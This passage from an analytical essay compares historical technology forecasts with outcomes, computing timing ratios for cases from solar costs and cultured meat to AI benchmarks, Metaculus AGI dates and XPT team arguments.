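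Fye and her colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the actual wait was within 30% of the forecast wait, which means a timing ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeds if the event happens between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead did.

The tolerance grows with the horizon, so a five-year forecast counts as a success if it is off by no more than a year and a half, and a fifteen-year forecast if it is off by no more than four and a half years. If errors grew in proportion to the horizon, the two success rates would be about equal. The fall to 14% means that long forecasts were worse even with the wider tolerance.

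Unlike Albright's panel, this method counts a forecast as a failure if the technology arrives much earlier than forecast. The success rates don't show how many of the 61 or 62% of shorter-range forecasts that failed did so for this reason. Fye and colleagues report that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events had happened. So experts often predicted the right events but got the dates wrong. That is a reason to trust a date based on a measured trend more than an expert's impression, but it doesn't show whether the experts' dates were too early or too late.

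Mullins released spreadsheets listing each forecast and how the team had scored it, so someone could count the early and late misses separately, though they would need to be careful. Open Philanthropy later commissioned Mullins to do a similar study of long-range forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One problem was that the study treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first occur in about a certain year. One of its forecasts, made in 1977, was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Suppose that cars had reached 27 in 1985 and stayed there. The forecast would be right about 2000, but if it were treated as a date for first reaching 27, it would have a timing ratio of 8 ÷ 23, or 0.35. Someone counting carelessly would record a very early arrival, though nobody had been surprised.

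### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest scores. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from work of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements that fell within their fields, giving 637 judgements. A technology counted if, in 2020 or earlier, someone in any country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use. The judges scored each statement on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

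The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements scored at least 0.5. Fye's figure for long horizons was far lower, at 14%, but the two studies scored different things. Suppose a technology forecast in 1996 to arrive in 2020 appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, but it would fail Fye's rule because the technology took 9 years instead of 24, a timing ratio of 0.38. Early arrivals like this might explain part of the gap between the two results, but nobody has rescored either set of forecasts by the other study's rule.

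Easy forecasts probably explain some of it too. The list includes the forecast that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which few people in the 1990s would have disputed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that anyone can get a high hit rate by making only safe predictions. To tell whether 0.76 is impressive, we would need to know how well an ordinary educated person, or someone extending a simple trend, would have done on the same statements. Almost no set of old forecasts includes this comparison.

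Information technology did better here as well. The 38 statements about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing alone scored 0.95, while weapons fired at a visible target scored 0.50. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious. But the same gap appeared in forecasts made about thirty years apart, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the failure rate for vehicle forecasts to software without adjusting it.

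A few of the 81 statements predicted that something would not be possible, so they could reveal early arrivals. The military analyst Michael O'Hanlon, for example, expected that networks in 2020 would lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield. American troops were already watching live drone video on portable receivers in the 2000s, so the technology arrived sooner than he forecast. The set has only about five such statements, nearly all from O'Hanlon, which is too few to estimate how often technologies arrive early.

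Kott and Perconti also mention a better-designed exercise. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine that they expected within thirty years and nine that they didn't. An error in the first group means the forecasters were too optimistic, and an error in the second means they were too pessimistic. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right, but the published summary doesn't give the number of errors in each group. Another project, TechCast, gives its average error at a ten-year horizon as "+3/-1 years", but Kott and Perconti don't explain whether plus means early or late, so it is unclear which way the technologies tended to miss their forecast dates.

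### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Scored forecasts have also featured in the dispute over AI. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, leaving out those who are famous because they got big things right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky responded by examining Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, who are famous for their science fiction, but he excluded the fiction itself. Arb Research, a small firm, searched 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction and scored the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

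| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Same share, technology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% |

Arb also graded each prediction for difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Asimov got 10 of his 21 harder predictions right, while Heinlein got one of 17. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers were mediocre forecasters but not hopeless. He argued that today's AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

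Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed. He scored a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking them by their results. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict that the record is "overall quite bad", and that this counts against attempts to predict the distant future now. Part of the disagreement is about how generously to score predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten that matched Arb's, seven got the same score, and the other three generally got harsher ones. Ten predictions are very few, and the AI scores could have been wrong, but a hit rate that depends this much on the judge can't settle whether futurists are "fine".

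The missing dates matter more for early arrivals. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This is reasonable for sorting predictions into long-range and short-range, but a timing ratio calculated from an invented date would be meaningless. In all four of the wrong predictions that Karnofsky quotes from Asimov and Clarke, the thing predicted had not happened by the date given. They include robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and ground vehicles that would hover by 2014.

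The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions are easier to place in time because he published them in 1999 for two specific years, 2009 and 2019. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false. For 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil too aggressive overall, with some notable hits.

Vague wording can make it unclear whether a technology arrived early or late. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If "wide access" means thousands of users, the technology might have arrived near the start of that range, but if it means billions, it arrived decades late. His review lists other weaknesses, including missing records, unstated confidence and weak incentives to be accurate. He had looked for a study of varied forecasts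 made at least ten years ahead that avoided all of these problems, but hadn't found one.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum writer who had tracked down many old predictions suggests that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge possibility much better but are often too optimistic about dates. This is only an impression, but it would explain much of this evidence. It also matches the history of powered flight, in which scientists ruled out too much and builders expected success too early.

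### Solar power and cultured meat

Unlike Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, forecasts of solar costs underestimated the pace of progress. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large computer models used to study climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

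These rates can be turned into timing ratios. If a forecaster expects costs to fall by a fraction *f* each year for *T* years, she expects them to end at (1 − *f*)ᵀ of their starting level. If they actually fall by a fraction *a* each year, they reach that level after *t* years, where (1 − *a*)ᵗ = (1 − *f*)ᵀ. So:

timing ratio = *t* ÷ *T* = ln(1 − *f*) ÷ ln(1 − *a*)

For the average projection, the ratio is ln(0.974) ÷ ln(0.85), or 0.16, so costs reached the level projected for 2020 in less than two years. Even a projected fall of 6% a year gives a ratio of only 0.38, so all 2,905 projections were pessimistic enough to fail Fye's 30% rule.

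Official projections of how much solar power the world would install were also far too low. In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that solar capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts by 2024. The world had roughly that much by the start of 2015, a timing ratio of about 0.3. The agency presents its figures as scenarios of what would follow from particular policies, not as forecasts. The climate models' projections are similarly conditional, but people who plan power stations need a best guess and often use such figures as one.

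*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that both experts and simple formulas underestimated progress in almost all of the six energy technologies it examined. The paper compared experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts generated by two formulas from the data available at the time. One formula assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The other, Wright's law, assumed that they fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The formulas' medians were closer to the actual costs than the experts' medians, and their ranges contained the actual costs much more often.

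Wright's law helps to explain why the errors were so large. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of capacity. World capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010 to about 710 at the end of 2020. That is slightly more than four doublings, which implies a fall in cost of about 60%. System costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% in total. A forecaster who expected only one doubling would have predicted a fall of 20%, and the higher predicted cost would have given her less reason to expect more building. Pessimism about cost and pessimism about growth therefore support each other, so a forecaster can hold both without noticing a contradiction.

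Solar's record isn't representative of energy technology in general, since green hydrogen and carbon capture have fallen far behind forecasts. Solar also differs from AlphaFold and flight because it could beat its forecasts without a new invention. Solar panels had existed since the 1950s, and forecasters only had to predict how quickly they would become cheap.

Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, has arrived later than forecast as consistently as solar has arrived earlier. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), Neil Dullaghan, a researcher at the charity Rethink Priorities, compiled 273 predictions, most of them first gathered by the magazine *Mother Jones*. Most came from the companies. Of the 84 that could be settled by then, 75 were wrong, and Dullaghan expected another 40 to fail by the end of the year. In June 2017, the company now called Eat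 Just said it would have cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018. It made its first sale in Singapore in December 2020, which gives a timing ratio of about 2.3.

Both records look stronger than they are because they contain so many forecasts. The 2,905 solar projections cover one technology over one decade, and many come from the same few models. The cultured-meat predictions mostly express one industry's hopes for the same few years. We can learn a lot about one technology from each set, but in a base rate across technologies, the two sets count as only one early arrival and one late one.

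The solar projections also came from modellers and officials with no product to sell, while the cultured-meat predictions came mainly from companies that needed investors. Solar's early arrival therefore doesn't contradict the prior that hype makes forecasts too optimistic. But the solar projections were already too late, so someone who read the climate models in 2010 and added a few years for hype would have made a less accurate forecast.

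### Jumps above the trend

AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden technological advances, approached the question without using forecasts at all. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes a search through 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured the size of a jump in years of ordinary progress:

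size of jump = (new record − record expected from the trend) ÷ (usual progress per year)

If the record height for buildings usually rises by one metre a year, a new building 120 metres above the trend represents a jump of 120 years of progress at the usual rate. The researchers found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram. Another was the 1987 discovery of a material that carried electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials did.

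Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump of that size, and 20 had a jump of at least ten years. These are upper limits for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump. Even so, large jumps were rare, at about one per thousand years of trend.

A jump in technological progress can still arrive later than forecast. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was one of the largest jumps on record, because messages had previously gone by ship and taken more than a week. But its promoters had founded their company in 1856 and tried to lay the cable in 1857, so by their schedule it was a year late. It failed within weeks, and a lasting cable came only in 1866, nine years late.

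The cost of solar power fell fairly steadily for decades, with no jump comparable to the telegraph's, but it still fell faster than in thousands of modelled projections. AlphaFold2 would not have made AI Impacts' list either, because it was only about four years ahead of the usual trend from 2018, and the list includes only jumps of ten years or more. A forecaster who concludes from this study that AGI is unlikely to come suddenly may be right, but the study doesn't show whether AGI will come sooner than people expect.

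### The share of early arrivals

The table shows the share of forecasts in each set for which the technology arrived early, on time, or late or never. "Up to" marks an upper limit where the scoring combines two outcomes. "On time" means within 30% of the forecast wait for Fye's forecasts, and by the deadline for the others. No study can separate "late" from "never", because a technology that has not arrived by the day of scoring may still arrive.

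| Forecasts | Early | On time | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Up to 45% | Up to 45% | About 55% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Up to 62% | 38–39% | Up to 62% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Up to 86% | 14% | Up to 86% |
| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | Up to about 80% | Up to about 80% | About 20% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
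| Way and colleagues' solar projections | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Meng and colleagues' six energy technologies | Almost all | Few | Few |
| Dullaghan's cultured-meat predictions | Up to 11% | Up to 11% | 89% |

Only the energy studies give a usable share of early arrivals, and they cover a handful of technologies. The share is unknown for every broad set of forecasts, so claims that technologies usually arrive late, or that early arrivals are common, go beyond what these studies measured. The best evidence on promoted technologies in general is Kahn and Wiener's list, where more than half came late or not at all. That is well below the nine in ten needed to support a strong prior that promoted technologies are overhyped. In computing and communication, only about a fifth missed the deadline.

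Two biases would remain even if every study recorded the direction of its errors. The first comes from leaving out forecasts that are still pending. Suppose that in 2000 people forecast 100 technologies for 2020. In fact 25 arrive in 2010, 25 in 2020 and 25 in 2030, and the other 25 never arrive. A reviewer who counts only technologies that have arrived gets a different answer depending on the date:

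| Date of review | Arrived so far | Of those, early | Share early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 2025 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75 | 25 | 33% |

The true share is 25%, but this reviewer never reaches it because the count leaves out technologies that never arrive. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake by scoring only forecasts whose dates have passed. If someone forecast in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2040, and it arrived in 2012, a review in 2015 would miss one of the clearest early arrivals. The remedy is to count every forecast made by a certain date, including those whose technologies have not yet arrived.

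The other bias is that a list of forecasts omits technologies nobody thought to forecast. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that many such lists came from workshops and surveys largely limited to Western, English-speaking experts, most of them over 40. It also warns that forecasters who rely only on historical data expect gradual improvement and leave themselves open to surprise. Kott and Perconti consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious as making a false forecast, but they did not try to count the technologies that forecasters missed.

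Clarke had noticed the same gap in 1962, when he divided inventions into those that people had long expected and those that surprised everyone, such as X-rays. Nobody in 1890 had forecast photographs of living bones, and doctors were taking them within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement at the end of 1895. A technology that nobody forecast has no timing ratio, but it came sooner than people expected, so leaving it out makes technology as a whole look slower than it is.

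This second bias matters less for AGI than it first appears to. People have been forecasting thinking machines for about 75 years, so AGI should be compared with other technologies that people forecast, such as flight and fusion, rather than with those that nobody forecast. Many of the forecast technologies took longer than predicted.

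## How forecasts about AI itself turned out

AI's own past is the closest reference class for AGI, and forecasters have misjudged AI progress in both directions. In recent years, most of them underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. Enthusiasts have for much longer been promising machines that can take over people's work, and most of the dates they gave have passed without such machines being built.

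### Four AI results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, including four about difficult tests for AI systems. The tests were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities that the two groups assigned in 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved.

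| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four surprises out of four are harder to attribute to bad luck than one would be. The results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised every score, so the chance of all four was not simply the product of the superforecasters' probabilities, which is about 3 in 100,000. Still, it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. The experts were also too pessimistic, but much less so.

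In July 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, exactly the threshold for gold. The median superforecaster had expected this in about 2035, and the median domain expert in about 2030. Counting from the end of the tournament in October 2022 to the middle of each forecast year, the timing ratios are:

- superforecasters: 2.7 ÷ 12.7 = 0.21
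- domain experts: 2.7 ÷ 7.7 = 0.35

The exact year depended partly on luck. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point in 2024, when they solved four of the six problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five problems that AI solved in 2025 were all significantly easier than the hardest one it solved in 2024, and the sixth was significantly harder. With different problems, AI could have won gold in 2024 or 2026. Even 2026 would give the experts a ratio of only 0.48, so the result would still have been early.

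Part of the error was underestimating how much companies would spend. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest AI training run in 2024 as $35 million, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters expected spending to grow about 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years and that big companies were cutting back. As with solar power, forecasters underestimated both investment and progress.

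In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. The best system then solved about 7% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, close to the score they had expected three years later.

Steinhardt at first thought that machine-learning researchers had expected even less progress than the forecasters had. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The superforecasters who misjudged the COVID-19 vaccines corrected themselves within about four months, but similar groups kept underestimating progress on AI benchmarks for several years.

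### The same people on climate technology

But the XPT's participants overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

In both fields the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This comparison is about the closest thing in the record to a direct test of the overhype prior, because one group discounted new technology more heavily than the other across several technologies at once.

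Applying the same correction for hype to every forecast would therefore have been a mistake. If an adviser in 2022 had extended every forecast timeline by 50%, the climate forecasts would have improved, but the experts' date for Olympiad gold would have moved from 2030 to 2034, further from the actual date of 2025.

A sceptic could reasonably keep the correction for hydrogen but drop it for software, because hydrogen needs new plants, cheap electricity and willing buyers, while a benchmark score needs only a trained model and the computers to run it. Forecasts of information technology also did better than forecasts of physical technology in the sets scored by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. But whether AGI is more like software or hydrogen depends on how it is defined. A demonstration of AGI resembles a benchmark result, while an AGI that does most of the economy's work also needs customers,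 permission and a great deal of electricity.

The evidence is thin because it covers only two climate technologies and four tests taken by mostly the same AI systems. The participants weren't promoting either technology, so their errors show that a general discount is unreliable but don't show that promoters' dates for AI are accurate.

### Why simple rules beat the forecasters

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One is to predict no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, someone who always predicts no change will nearly always be right about whether a rare disaster will occur within two years, while a forecaster who gives it a 5% chance loses a little accuracy each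 time it doesn't happen.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The study found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend. The institute's result is therefore a good reason to start from a trend, but it provides little evidence about AI in particular, where the no-change rule would have missed every improvement in the table.

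Forecasts that extrapolate past trends can be badly wrong about AI too. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). At that rate, reaching 75% would have taken another 56 years, but OpenAI's o3 model did it in December 2024.

The resolved questions also don't show whom to trust about the distant future, because participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

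### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. By his count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They also expected it to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but it still hadn't, so the wait was already about twice as long as forecast.

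Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time, as of 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none were late. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024.

The size of the errors is more informative. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the start of the range in which the researchers were 90% confident. Some had happened before the survey began, including a program that beat champion poker players in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that the question must mean something harder. That excuse doesn't cover the five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, which gives ratios of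 roughly 0.03 to 0.06. (All five came from one program, so they amount to one large surprise.)

Alexander suggests that people pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable and repeat it whenever asked. Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is a joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later, about half the shift that Platt's Law implies. People who forecast this way are too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later, like the imaginary sceptic who always put flight fifty years away. The researchers could therefore look prescient in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022 without changing how they made forecasts.

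### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for a newsletter called AI Digest. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the argument from past hype applied to short forecasts, this group should have expected too much progress. The table gives their results on benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It shows the best scores from before and after OpenAI announced o3 where the announcement changed them while the survey was open.

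| Benchmark | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

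Respondents were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified. Their Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark scores was not enough to tell which group was right about AGI.

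LEAP's panelists were more cautious. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

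A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models had each solved one before, for a total of three different problems. The jump from one problem to five is real, but percentages based on 15 problems make small differences look large. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours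 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

That passed the public's forecast but not yet the other two, so this figure alone doesn't show that AI reached those levels early, although it had covered most of the expected distance with more than seven months to go. The same survey asked when the time would reach eight hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR estimated that, over the long run, these times double about every seven months. At that pace, going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than ten months, so the median expert expected progress to slow considerably.

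Another LEAP forecast has ended in a dispute over what counts as success. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, confirms that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that AI had matched them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems were compared with old results. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster on the test had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the price.

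### AI that came late

The best-known forecasts that expected AI progress too soon come from the founders of AI research. In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

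More recent forecasts concerned driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast date | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 3.9 |
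| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least 3 |
| Brin | 2012 | Public can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | October 2020, in Phoenix | 1.6 |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |

These examples are as hand-picked as the famous early arrivals, so their average is meaningless. But the overhype prior is about forecasts by people who are building the technology or running a company that is, and all four forecasters fit that description, unlike the XPT's superforecasters. As with powered flight, whether AI came early or late depends a great deal on whose forecast one checks.

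Forecasts from a more careful group of optimists have also been too early so far. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but no system had reached that level by the end of the year. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario, though many of its descriptive predictions were on track.

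Two thirds of the pace means a timing ratio of about 1.5, so an event the scenario places 30 months after publication would take 45. That delay is small compared with Simon's. If the ratio held, the scenario's main events would still happen before 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also wrote down dates and numbers that they could check within a year, which few earlier enthusiasts did.

### How Metaculus's dates for general AI have moved

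AGI forecasts can't have a timing ratio yet, but changes in them can still be informative. On one popular Metaculus question, forecasters predict when a "weakly general" AI will pass a Turing test, do well on a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and learn a video game. The median forecast was 2055 at first and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could identify, and fell again in April 2022, just after Google published results for a model called PaLM. Those results confirmed that larger models kept improving but introduced no new principle.

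On a harder question, about the first truly general AI, the median forecast was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites these figures along with the XPT superforecasters' 2.3%. It concludes that nobody can predict when the technology will arrive and that governments should act without waiting for a date. The figures support that conclusion better than they support any particular year. If later forecasts are better informed, the 16-year drop between 2021 and 2023 suggests that the 2021 median was much too late, but it doesn't show that the 2023 median is right.

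Since then the forecast dates have stopped moving earlier or have moved later. During 2025, the median for weakly general AI was in 2027. In July 2026 it was August 2028, according to Metaculus's own list of questions, so the date had moved later about as fast as time passed, as in Platt's Law. This may be partly because the question requires one system to meet every condition, and no company is obliged to run the tests. The median for the harder question was October 2032 in July 2026, barely different from three years earlier.

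Metaculus users have forecast AI better than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the two on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and the users beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The margin was smaller on AI either because AI is harder to forecast or because the site's questions about it are harder.

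### Benchmarks and economic effects

Most of the results above that came earlier than forecast are test scores, and most of those that came later are products that had to work in the world. A model that outscores human experts on RE-Bench can't necessarily do their jobs, because the benchmark's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while AI companies' researchers work on many things at once in programs with millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, made the general point that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

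Revenue is the main exception. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Even some of the people most optimistic about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. If revenue grew steadily through the year, it passed $16 billion after about seven months, a timing ratio of 0.6.

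Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Revenue is also a limited measure of what AI can do. A law firm might pay for an assistant that drafts letters and still keep all its lawyers. Benchmark scores and sales that rose sooner than forecast make AGI by LEAP's definition more plausible, but neither measures how much of a whole job a system can do without help.

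## How often forecasters cited early arrivals when forecasting AGI

If forecasters had already allowed for technologies that came early, adjusting their AGI forecasts for those cases now would count them twice. Their written reasons are the best evidence of what they considered. In the extracts that the XPT's organisers published, several teams mentioned AI progress that had come sooner than expected, but none mentioned a technology outside AI that arrived early.

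### A count of the XPT teams' reasons

Each XPT team summarised the arguments its members had made on each question. Hadshar sorted passages from these summaries by argument and quoted them in footnotes, identifying nine teams by the numbers 336 to 344. Hadshar also quoted passages from the same teams in a companion post on AI risk. The table counts a team as "yes" if at least one passage in either post clearly makes the point.

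| Team | Past predictions were too optimistic | AI came sooner than expected | Another technology came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | Yes | No | No |
| 337 | Yes | No | No |
| 338 | No | No | No |
| 339 | No | No | No |
| 340 | Yes | No | No |
| 341 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 342 | Arguably | No | No |
| 343 | No | Yes | No |
| 344 | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 or 5 | 3 | 0 |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Team 342 complained that Yudkowsky had a record of incorrect predictions, but didn't say that he had expected things too soon. Team 343 cited two critics who call current expectations of AI too aggressive, but the dates in those forecasts haven't passed. Hadshar groups a passage from team 340 with those about faster-than-expected progress, but the passage is about a future fall in computing costs, so it doesn't count here.

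Forecasters often cited Ray Kurzweil as an example of over-optimism. Team 336 wrote that his bold claims about imminent AGI "didn't pan out", though his best-known date for human-level AI is 2029, then still seven years away. Team 337 made a better case by citing his predictions for 2019, most of which had failed. Team 341, however, listed Kurzweil among the people who had studied the subject long enough to deserve some deference.

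The teams that cited AI successes that came earlier than forecast were mostly vague about whose forecasts AI had beaten. Team 343 wrote that AI researchers had a strong record of achieving seemingly impossible tasks within a decade or two. Team 341 said that new models such as DeepMind's Gato, which can play video games and control a robot arm, had surprised many observers. It also noted that Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI had moved six years closer during 2022.

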